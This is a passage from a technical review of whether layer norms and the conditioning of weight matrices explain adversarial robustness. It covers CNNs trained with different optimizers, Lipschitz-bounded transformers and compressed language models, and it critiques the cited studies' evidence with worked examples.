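In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) tested the common belief that small layer norms make a network robust. The exact spectral norm of a convolutional layer is slow to compute, so they derived formulas for two other norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer is the most that any output value can change when each input value changes by at most 1. For a convolution, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter, so a filter that adds two neighbouring pixels has a norm of 2. The ℓ1 norm is the largest total change in the output when a single input value changes by 1. For a layer with 512 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and 256 input channels, 100 computations of the ℓ∞ norm took 0.009 seconds, compared with 490 seconds for an exact method based on singular values.

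Liang and Huang then trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of constraint: weight decay, norm decay and singular value clipping. Norm decay adds β times the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the loss. Singular value clipping lowers every singular value above a threshold to that threshold. None of these networks had adversarial training, and all had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 or 8/255, so they compared them at 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

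| Constraint | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻² | 91.6 / 56.3 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 23.7 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻³ | 91.7 / 60.5 | 94.1 / 33.7 | 93.9 / 32.8 | 94.4 / 30.3 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻⁴ | 90.1 / 60.6 | 93.1 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 37.0 | 92.3 / 30.0 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻⁵ | 90.2 / 60.3 | 92.7 / 40.9 | 92.4 / 34.8 | 91.3 / 31.0 |
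| Clipping at 0.5 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.9 / 27.7 |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 89.1 / 52.2 | 94.0 / 41.7 | 94.2 / 35.6 | 93.4 / 28.8 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 29.0 |
| Clipping at 2.0 | 89.9 / 56.7 | 93.8 / 39.8 | 94.2 / 37.4 | 92.4 / 28.8 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | 88.1 / 56.5 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.7 / 29.2 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻³ | 91.1 / 62.5 | 93.4 / 37.7 | 93.8 / 36.0 | 92.3 / 31.1 |
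| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻⁴ | 90.6 / 61.1 | 93.5 / 38.3 | 93.3 / 38.2 | 91.6 / 28.1 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻⁵ | 90.8 / 60.1 | 93.4 / 37.5 | 93.3 / 36.7 | 91.9 / 34.3 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² | 91.8 / 56.9 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 93.4 / 23.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻³ | 91.1 / 60.0 | 93.8 / 34.7 | 93.6 / 31.0 | 92.0 / 27.7 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻⁴ | 90.8 / 60.8 | 93.1 / 38.9 | 92.8 / 37.6 | 91.8 / 27.9 |
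| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻⁵ | 90.6 / 60.1 | 93.0 / 37.6 | 93.2 / 37.4 | 91.9 / 30.6 |

The constraints raised clean accuracy in 43 of the 64 cases and lowered robust accuracy in 42. Liang and Huang call the loss of robustness slight, which is fair for the weaker settings. The strongest setting of each method in the table lowered robust accuracy on every network, by 7.8 points on average. Smaller differences may be due to chance. On ResNet-18, for example, robust accuracy was 37.0% without weight decay, 40.9% with the weakest setting and 33.9% with the second weakest, which looks more like variation between runs than a trend.

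Batch normalization complicates conclusions about norms because it largely undoes any shrinking of the weights in the preceding layer. Liang and Huang found that the norms of some batch normalization layers exploded as the penalties shrank those of the convolutional layers. When they also held the batch normalization norms at 5, robust accuracy at the two weakest norm decay settings stayed within five points of that of the unpenalised networks.

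Of the three constraints, clipping is the most clearly connected to κ. It lowers the largest singular values and leaves the smallest alone, so a clipping step can lower κ but never raise it. Clipping singular values of 3, 2 and 1 at 1.5, for example, reduces κ from 3 to 1.5. Liang and Huang clipped the singular values of the whole convolution, not just those of its filter matrix. Clipping lowered robust accuracy in 12 of the 16 cases in the table. ResNet-18 was the exception. Its robust accuracy rose at three of the four thresholds and was highest, at 44.1%, with a still lower threshold of 0.1. Goldblum and colleagues also lost robustness when they clipped a ResNet-18, though they fine-tuned a trained network. The result does not establish how κ affects robustness, because clipping also lowers the spectral norm, the smallest singular values may stay tiny, and Liang and Huang do not report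 κ.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang next trained the same four networks with three kinds of adversarial training: the standard method with PGD, adversarial logit pairing, and TRADES. The last two also penalise differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. The layers of the robust networks had ℓ∞ norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks, and much larger in SENet-18.

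The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Liang and Huang started adversarial training at 0.1, ten times the rate in their experiments with norm penalties. If the ordinary networks came from those experiments, the higher rate alone could have produced larger weights.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern from 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It divides the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin, so that scaling up a network's scores does not by itself raise the result. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. However, the margin was measured on clean images for the ordinary networks and on attacked images for the adversarially trained ones. Attacks reduce margins, so this difference accounts for some of the gap. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially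 Robust Generalization* (2023) likewise describes spectral complexity, which grows with the spectral norms of the weights, as significantly larger after adversarial training.

In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, penalising the product of the norms during adversarial training made a network more robust, so these comparisons do not mean that larger norms help. Adversarial training may need larger weights to fit its harder task, while unnecessarily large weights still do harm.

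Layer norms are also a poor guide to κ, which depends equally on the smallest singular value. An earlier paper, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), plots all the singular values of one weight matrix from a DenseNet, another convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-100. After ordinary training, a few values were much larger than the rest. Adversarial training made the values smaller but left the spectrum just as skewed, whereas a penalty on the spectral norm flattened it. The paper describes the other matrices as similar. The smaller norms are contrary to Liang and Huang's finding, and the unchanged skew suggests that adversarial training did little to improve conditioning.

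### Robust networks with enormous norms

Liang and Huang also prove two propositions that explain why layer norms can be a poor guide. First, the norms of all layers can be arbitrarily large while the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. An example is diag(1000, 0) followed by a ReLU and diag(0, 1000). The first layer erases the second coordinate and the second layer erases the first, so the output is zero for every input, perturbed or not, even though both layers have a spectral norm of 1,000.

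This network is useless as a classifier, but large weights can also cancel in a useful one. The κ of each layer can be just as misleading, as the earlier example of rescaled layers showed.

Liang and Huang's second proposition is that a network can classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so the regions an attacker can reach from different classes never overlap, and a network can in principle label each region correctly. They cite measurements showing that CIFAR-10 satisfies this assumption for budgets well above the usual ones.

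The proof puts the steep part of the function where there are no images. Suppose every image, attacked or not, has values between 0 and 1. The proof adds two distant regions, one with values from 2 to 3 and the other with values from u to 4, where u is slightly above 3. The network must output between −1.2 and −1 on the first region and between 0 and 0.2 on the second, so its output rises by at least 1 across the gap. As u approaches 3, the gap shrinks to zero and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. The classifier stays fully robust because no attacked image comes near the gap.

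Both results are compatible with the certificates of orthogonal networks, because a small Lipschitz constant is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. They are existence proofs, so they do not show that training finds such networks. Liang and Huang infer that robustness depends on how steep the function is near the images, and suggest that constraining every layer may leave the network less freedom to become flat there.

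Measurements of the Jacobian support this emphasis on local behaviour. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) computed the singular values of the Jacobian of the network without its last layer, at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training reduced these values substantially, while penalising the layers' spectral norms barely changed them. Penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value at the training images also reduced them, and made the network as robust as adversarial training did. Smaller singular values mean lower absolute sensitivity, but not necessarily a lower κ.

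### An orthogonal network under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang's most direct evidence on κ is a brief test in their introduction. They ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network published by Li and colleagues, which uses exactly orthogonal BCOP convolutions. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, and its robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 8.4%. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5% under the same attack.

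An ordinary network typically scores about 0% on this test, so the BCOP network is somewhat more robust, but it also misclassifies far more clean images. Li and colleagues designed it to withstand small ℓ2 perturbations, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a much larger ℓ2 norm. Even so, convolutions with κ = 1 and a capped Lipschitz constant protected the network far less than adversarial training does. Liang and Huang add that BCOP changes the network's architecture as well as its norms, so the source of its small gain is also uncertain.

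### Muon and balanced updates

Yan and colleagues did measure κ during adversarial training, while comparing three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient, usually combined with earlier gradients. AdamW also divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the update of each weight matrix as a matrix and evens out its singular values. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one Muon step has four parts:

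1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, M.
2. Divide M by its Frobenius norm to get X.
3. Replace X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, and repeat this a few times.
4. Multiply the weights W by 1 − ηλ and subtract ηX.

The third part applies the Parseval formula, with β = 1/2, to the update instead of the weights. If M has singular values 3, 2 and 1, dividing it by its Frobenius norm gives 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27, and five repetitions of the formula bring these to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. As Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, the ideal update keeps the singular directions of M and sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Ignoring weight decay, one such update changes a layer's output by at most η times the length of the layer's input.

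An orthogonal update does not make the weights orthogonal, and it can worsen their conditioning. If W is diag(10, 1) and the update subtracts 0.1 from both diagonal entries, W becomes diag(9.9, 0.9) and κ rises from 10 to 11. If the update adds 0.1 to both entries instead, κ falls to about 9.2.

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) finds a similar dependence in a simplified regression model, where the data determine whether Muon-style updates even out the singular values. In practice, Muon often produces weights with more even singular values than other optimizers do. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports this relative to Adam, on which AdamW is based, for transformers trained from ten random starts.

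### The ceiling on the spectral norm

Yan and colleagues prove that Muon limits how large the weights can grow. Let c be the amount by which the spectral norm of the approximately orthogonal update may exceed 1. One step then gives

‖W_new‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ) ‖W‖₂ + η(1 + c)

Weight decay removes more as the norm grows, while the update can add at most a fixed amount. The two are equal when the norm is (1 + c)/λ, and a norm that starts below this value cannot exceed it. Yan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, which makes this limit about 2,200.

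The largest spectral norms in their networks were between about 1 and 55, so the ceiling never took effect. The ceiling is also useless as a certificate, as they acknowledge. Multiplying the ceilings of an 18-layer network gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10⁶⁰.

They present the ceiling as a difference between Muon and AdamW, and weight norms grew large in some of their AdamW networks. But AdamW should have a ceiling too, because dividing each entry by its typical size limits how large the update can be. That ceiling is much higher, since a 512 × 512 update with every entry equal to 1 has a spectral norm of 512. Both ceilings limit only the largest singular value, so neither bounds κ.

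### Robust accuracy by optimizer

In their main experiment on PreActResNet-18, Yan and colleagues trained the network adversarially with ten-step attacks, choosing an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 budget at random for each batch. They report accuracy under the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at the usual budgets, which counts an image only if the network withstands all three. "Best" refers to the point in training with the highest ℓ∞ robustness on validation images, and "last" to the end of training.

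| Optimizer | Clean, best | Union, best | Clean, last | Union, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.21% | 40.37% | 81.22% | 35.07% |
| Muon | 77.48% | 39.27% | 84.81% | 37.83% |
| AdamW | 66.26% | 36.53% | 69.98% | 32.38% |

SGD was slightly ahead of Muon at its best point, and Muon was ahead at the end. Muon also reached the robustness of SGD in about a third of the training time. Muon adds little computation. On a much larger network, 100 passes over the data took 52 hours 45 minutes with Muon and 51 hours 59 minutes with SGD.

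Yan and colleagues computed the mean κ across layers every five passes. It stayed near 5 throughout training with Muon and was similar with SGD, but with AdamW it rose to about 50 within the first 30 passes. When they plotted robust accuracy against κ, the points for SGD and Muon clustered at low κ and high robustness, and those for AdamW at high κ and lower robustness. They suggest that robustness may depend on how balanced the singular values of the Jacobian are, and not only on their size.

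### Weighing the correlation

AdamW had the highest κ of the three optimizers on this network but the smallest spectral norms, so larger layer norms cannot explain its weakness. This favours κ over the Lipschitz constant as an explanation. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) found, by contrast, that in ordinary training SGD gave smaller Lipschitz bounds and better robustness than Adam and a related optimizer. The Lipschitz explanation might still apply to the larger networks of Yan and colleagues, where AdamW had the largest norms.

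The correlation is weak evidence, because many points on the plot come from the same training run. There are only three optimizers, and two of them have almost the same κ. The comparison is therefore effectively between AdamW and the other two, and any other way AdamW differs from them could explain the correlation.

The optimizers also differed in clean accuracy. At its best point, AdamW was 12.95 points behind SGD on clean images but only 3.84 points behind under attack. It kept 55% of its clean accuracy under the union of attacks, compared with 51% for both SGD and Muon. At the end of training, AdamW kept 46%, SGD 43% and Muon 45%. By this measure, the AdamW network was the least fragile despite being the worst-conditioned, and its low robust accuracy reflects how poorly it classified clean images. Yan and colleagues propose that good conditioning helps gradients pass evenly through the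 network during training. That would explain why a poorly conditioned network loses accuracy on all images, without making κ a cause of adversarial fragility.

Changes over time also fit the conditioning argument poorly. After 10 to 15 passes, AdamW's union accuracy was around 30–38% and SGD's around 25–35%, although AdamW's κ was already climbing and SGD's was not. Later, AdamW kept improving with κ near 50, while SGD lost 5.3 points between its peak and the end of training despite its low κ.

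The ranking of the optimizers also depends on the perturbations used in training. The table gives union accuracy at each network's best point.

| Trained against | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 40.37% | 39.27% | 36.53% |
| ℓ∞ only | 8.05% | 10.16% | 10.07% |
| ℓ1 only | 17.10% | 23.63% | 21.83% |
| ℓ2 only | 20.52% | 22.85% | 19.97% |

AdamW's union accuracy was 2.0 points higher than SGD's after training against ℓ∞ perturbations and 4.7 points higher after training against ℓ1. Yan and colleagues do not report κ separately for these runs. If AdamW produced badly conditioned networks in all of them, then networks with a high κ had higher union accuracy than SGD's in two of the four cases. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the three optimizers were within 0.8 points of one another.

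The mean of the layers' κ values may also misrepresent the network. If 17 of a network's 18 layers have κ = 5 and the other has κ = 815, the mean is 50. A single layer with one nearly unused direction could therefore account for most of AdamW's figure. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in terms of the Jacobian, but they measured the weight matrices, whose κ can be high when the Jacobian's is low.

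The learning rate is another possible cause. Yan and colleagues state a single initial rate of 1.0 for all their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which is far above the usual rate of about 0.001 for AdamW. In their ImageNet experiment, SGD worked with a rate of 1.0, but AdamW and Muon needed 0.0001. If AdamW really ran at 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the poorly chosen rate could explain both the high κ and the low clean accuracy.

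The choice of optimizer can also affect robustness without changing κ. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) analyses a linear classification problem in which an adaptive method, which rescales each weight's update as AdamW does, spreads weight over more input features as the training set grows. An attacker can exploit all of these features, so robustness falls. SGD puts most of the weight on the one useful feature and stays robust. The classifier outputs a single score, so its weight matrix has one row and one singular value, and κ is 1 for both optimizers.

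The low κ under SGD shows that adversarial training can produce robust networks with fairly well-conditioned layers, without any penalty or constraint on κ. It does not show that adversarial training lowers κ, because Yan and colleagues did not report κ for the same network after ordinary training. SGD also does not always produce well-conditioned layers. Cisse and colleagues trained fully connected networks with SGD and found widely spread singular values. Adding weight decay pushed many of these values towards zero, especially in the later layers.

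Yan and colleagues did not set κ directly in any of their runs. A test of whether κ matters would change only the conditioning of the weights and keep the optimizer and learning rate fixed. Liu and colleagues came closer to this by comparing penalties on an adversarially trained network, where Parseval orthogonality helped slightly at the smaller attack budget but hurt at the larger one.

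## Transformers and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were convolutional or fully connected image classifiers. Language models are transformers, which contain a kind of layer that the product bound does not cover. Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images, because an attacker can change a pixel value very slightly but has to replace, add or remove at least one whole token (a word or piece of a word).

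### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through alternating attention and fully connected blocks. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and the softmax function converts these products into positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

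*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded. The proof shows that when a token's vector is zero, the layer's sensitivity there grows with the variance of the other tokens.

Self-attention can magnify a small change in its input. Suppose each token is a single number, the query, key and value weights all equal 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's query is 0, so it gives every token the same attention weight and its output is the average, 0. Changing the first token to 0.01 shifts these weights slightly towards 10 and away from −10, and the output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100 instead, the factor for very small changes is about 6,700.

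The relative change also grows 67-fold. The layer's outputs for the other two tokens stay at almost exactly 10 and −10, so the whole output has nearly the same norm as the whole input. Every weight matrix here has κ = 1, so conditioning the weights of an attention layer does not limit its sensitivity, even in relative terms.

On a bounded set of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is finite. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), the restriction to bounded inputs is unimportant in practice because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. However, a finite constant can be far too large to guarantee anything.

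### Capping the weights during training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose Lipschitz constant stayed below a known bound throughout training. They replaced the usual sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average, as Cisse and colleagues did in Parseval networks. They divided the dot products in attention by the query dimension d instead of the usual √d, and multiplied attention's output by 1/3. Attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided that the root mean square (RMS) of each vector's entries is at most 1. They also removed layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so that every operation has a finite Lipschitz constant.

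After every training step, they limit the singular values of each weight matrix to a cap, σmax. They compared several ways of doing this, including:

- Spectral normalization rescales the whole matrix so that its largest singular value equals the cap. This leaves κ unchanged.
- The spectral soft cap replaces each singular value σ with s = σ − ασ³, and then s with s + αs³. Large values shrink much more than small ones. With α = 0.1, for example, 2 becomes 1.37 while 0.5 barely changes, so κ falls from 4 to 2.75.
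- A projection pushes all the singular values towards 1, and therefore κ as well.

On a small fully connected CIFAR-10 network, spectral normalization and two versions of the cap came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay. The projection came within 4% but not within 1%. Forcing the singular values to be equal thus seems to reduce accuracy slightly more than limiting only the largest, although Newhouse and colleagues used a single random seed.

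Small transformers can perform well under a tight Lipschitz bound. One with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. A tight bound reduced performance much more in a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

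| Weight constraint | σmax | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard architecture) | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
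| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, accuracy fell by almost half. The loss of 5.047 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the standard model. Matching the standard model took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

The bound grows so fast because of attention. Once vectors exceed an RMS size of 1, the bound for an attention layer grows with the size of the values multiplied by that of the queries or keys. The largest possible size of these vectors also grows from block to block, so the bounds compound. Over the model's 24 blocks, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ averages a factor of 10¹¹ per block. The true constant is probably far lower, since the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. The caps did make training more stable,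 as the same modified architecture diverged without them.

Even the bound of 10 guarantees little against an attacker who swaps words. The embeddings have an RMS size of 1, so two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart, and swapping one for the other could move the output by up to 14.

Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness only on two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, not on their transformers. Both networks had about 45% clean accuracy. One, trained with Muon and the soft cap, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the capped network's accuracy fell more slowly as the allowed ℓ2 perturbation grew. This supports limiting the Lipschitz constant, but the networks also differed in optimizer and learning rate, and Newhouse and colleagues do not report κ for either.

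### Singular values under Muon and AdamW

Muon with weight decay λ bounds the spectral norm by 1/λ, but this bound was too high to matter in the adversarial training experiments of Yan and colleagues. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, used much stronger weight decay. With λ = 2 the bound is 0.5, and all the singular values of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell below it within about 400 steps. The bound also held in language models with 100 million and 300 million parameters.

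Chen and colleagues then compared the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model after training with Muon and with AdamW. They describe the singular values as consistently regularized under Muon and found no such effect under AdamW. They plot the distributions of singular values but do not give condition numbers, which the ceiling does not limit. They did not test robustness.

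Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested the robustness of language models to random typing errors. They trained models with 124 million and 354 million parameters, then randomly inserted, deleted, swapped or mistyped characters in the test text. The models trained with Muon predicted the corrupted text better than those trained with Adam for every type of error. In the smaller model, the activations also varied along more directions with Muon. Their effective rank, here a measure of how many directions carry most of the variation, averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

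These results concern the singular values of activations, which depend on the data as well as the weights, and Ruan and colleagues do not report κ for the weights. In their vision transformer, more evenly spread singular values did not always come with greater robustness. SGD gave a higher average effective rank than Adam (3.39 versus 1.86), but Adam did better on corrupted images. Random errors are also much weaker than adversarial attacks. In adversarially trained vision transformers, Yan and colleagues found Muon more robust than AdamW but less robust than SGD.

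### Compressed language models under attack

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) make the most direct claim that κ matters in language models. They compressed two trained models, LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B, by replacing weight matrices with low-rank versions. The simplest method, SVD, keeps the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. FWSVD also accounts for each weight's importance, and BASEL selects directions by their relevance to the task. The percentage in each setting is the sum of the retained singular values divided by the sum of all singular values, so a lower percentage means more compression.

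The tests cover three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). The attacked versions come from AdvGLUE++, a ready-made collection built with methods such as TextBugger, which introduces misspellings, and TextFooler, which substitutes similar words. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the attacked inputs compared with the clean ones. A negative figure means the model did better on the attacked inputs.

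| Model and method | Task | Uncompressed | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, SVD | SST-2 | 18.78 | 17.32 | 19.62 | −3.53 |
| | QQP | 37.51 | 16.42 | 9.94 | 1.64 |
| | MNLI | 6.80 | 2.33 | −3.24 | 13.40 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, FWSVD | SST-2 | 18.78 | 15.39 | 30.16 | 5.88 |
| | QQP | 37.51 | 5.57 | 13.59 | 4.84 |
| | MNLI | 6.80 | 25.47 | 22.90 | 10.00 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, BASEL | SST-2 | 18.78 | 3.48 | 13.46 | −0.61 |
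| | QQP | 37.51 | 5.63 | 11.21 | 2.01 |
| | MNLI | 6.80 | 18.20 | 6.37 | 17.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, SVD | SST-2 | 21.9 | 2.31 | 0.015 | – |
| | QQP | 63.4 | 1.17 | 0.020 | – |
| | MNLI | 23.7 | 16.17 | 2.33 | – |

Compression reduced the loss of accuracy in all six comparisons for Qwen-2.5 and in 19 of 27 for LLaMA-2. On MNLI, however, it increased the loss in six of LLaMA-2's nine comparisons. Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank compression tends to improve adversarial robustness.

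### Small losses and low accuracy

Asante and colleagues report how much accuracy the models lose under attack but not their clean accuracy, so a robust model and one that guesses could look the same in their results. A model that ignores its input and guesses loses no accuracy under attack, so a small drop suggests robustness only if the model was accurate to begin with.

Several figures suggest that compression badly damaged the models. Under attack, the uncompressed Qwen-2.5 lost 63.4 points on QQP, but after SVD at 50% it lost 0.02. Deleting singular values is unlikely to have made the model immune to attacks that had been so effective. In the same study, LLaMA-2's accuracy at judging whether an action is wrong, without examples in the prompt, fell from 52.92% to 12.84% after SVD at 50% and to 5.01% at 30%.

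*SAES-SVD* (2026), which develops a better compression method, reports that compressing the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with plain SVD gives perplexities between about 39,000 and 79,000. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, so the compressed models predicted text worse than uniform guessing. *SAES-SVD* uses a smaller model than Asante and colleagues and defines compression differently, so its figures do not show how accurate their models were.

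The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because AdvGLUE++ is a fixed set of inputs and nobody searched for changes that would fool the compressed models in particular. The losses vary widely for reasons other than compression. The uncompressed LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters lost 0.14 points on SST-2, while the larger one lost 18.78. Fine-tuning the smaller model on mathematics raised its SST-2 loss to 34.54 points but lowered its QQP loss from 9.90 to 0.97.

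### Whether a lower κ explains the results

Asante and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to a lower κ, citing the product bound of Savostianova and colleagues. They argue that removing the smallest singular values lowers κ because the smallest remaining value is larger. For plain SVD, this is true by definition if κ is computed from the smallest non-zero singular value. For example, removing the 1 from singular values of 3, 2 and 1 lowers κ from 3 to 1.5. FWSVD and BASEL do not necessarily remove the smallest values, so they may not lower κ.

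Cutting singular values does not make a layer less sensitive in relative terms, however. For example, the matrix diag(3, 2, 1) maps the input (0, 0.1, 1) to (0, 0.2, 1). Adding 0.1 to the first entry changes the input by 10% of its length and the output by 29%. Cutting the smallest singular value turns the matrix into diag(3, 2, 0) and the output into (0, 0.2, 0), so the same perturbation changes the output by 150%. The magnification rises from 3 to 15 while κ falls by half. The largest singular value is still 3, so the layer's Lipschitz constant stays the same.

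*Decomposed Trust* does not test κ as a cause, because Asante and colleagues did not measure κ in any model or vary it at a fixed rank. The pattern across compression levels does not support their explanation either. Cutting further, from 70% to 50%, increased the accuracy loss in five of the nine LLaMA-2 comparisons. With plain SVD, where cutting further cannot raise κ, the loss on SST-2 rose from 17.32 to 19.62 points.

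Their layer-by-layer analysis points to a different weakness, the embedding layer. They measured how much each kind of layer's influence on the loss changed between clean and attacked inputs, and the embedding layer's influence changed most in all eight LLaMA-2 models they ranked. This layer turns a changed word into a different vector before any attention or fully connected block acts on it. The product bound depends on the size of this first change, which better conditioning in the later layers does not reduce.

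Savostianova and colleagues found that low rank worsened both κ and robustness in image networks. Asante and colleagues saw the opposite effect on κ because they truncated the spectrum of a finished model, which can only narrow the range of the non-zero singular values. Savostianova and colleagues trained their networks at low rank, so the remaining singular values kept changing and nothing stopped them from spreading apart.

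The opposite effect on robustness is harder to attribute to κ, because the studies also differ in their models, attacks and damage to clean accuracy. Measuring the drop in accuracy instead of accuracy under attack does not explain the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM at a budget of 0.006, accuracy fell by 45 points for the full-size VGG16 of Savostianova and colleagues and by 58 points for the plain factorization with 80% of the parameters removed. That compressed network was still accurate on clean images, so a large drop was possible.
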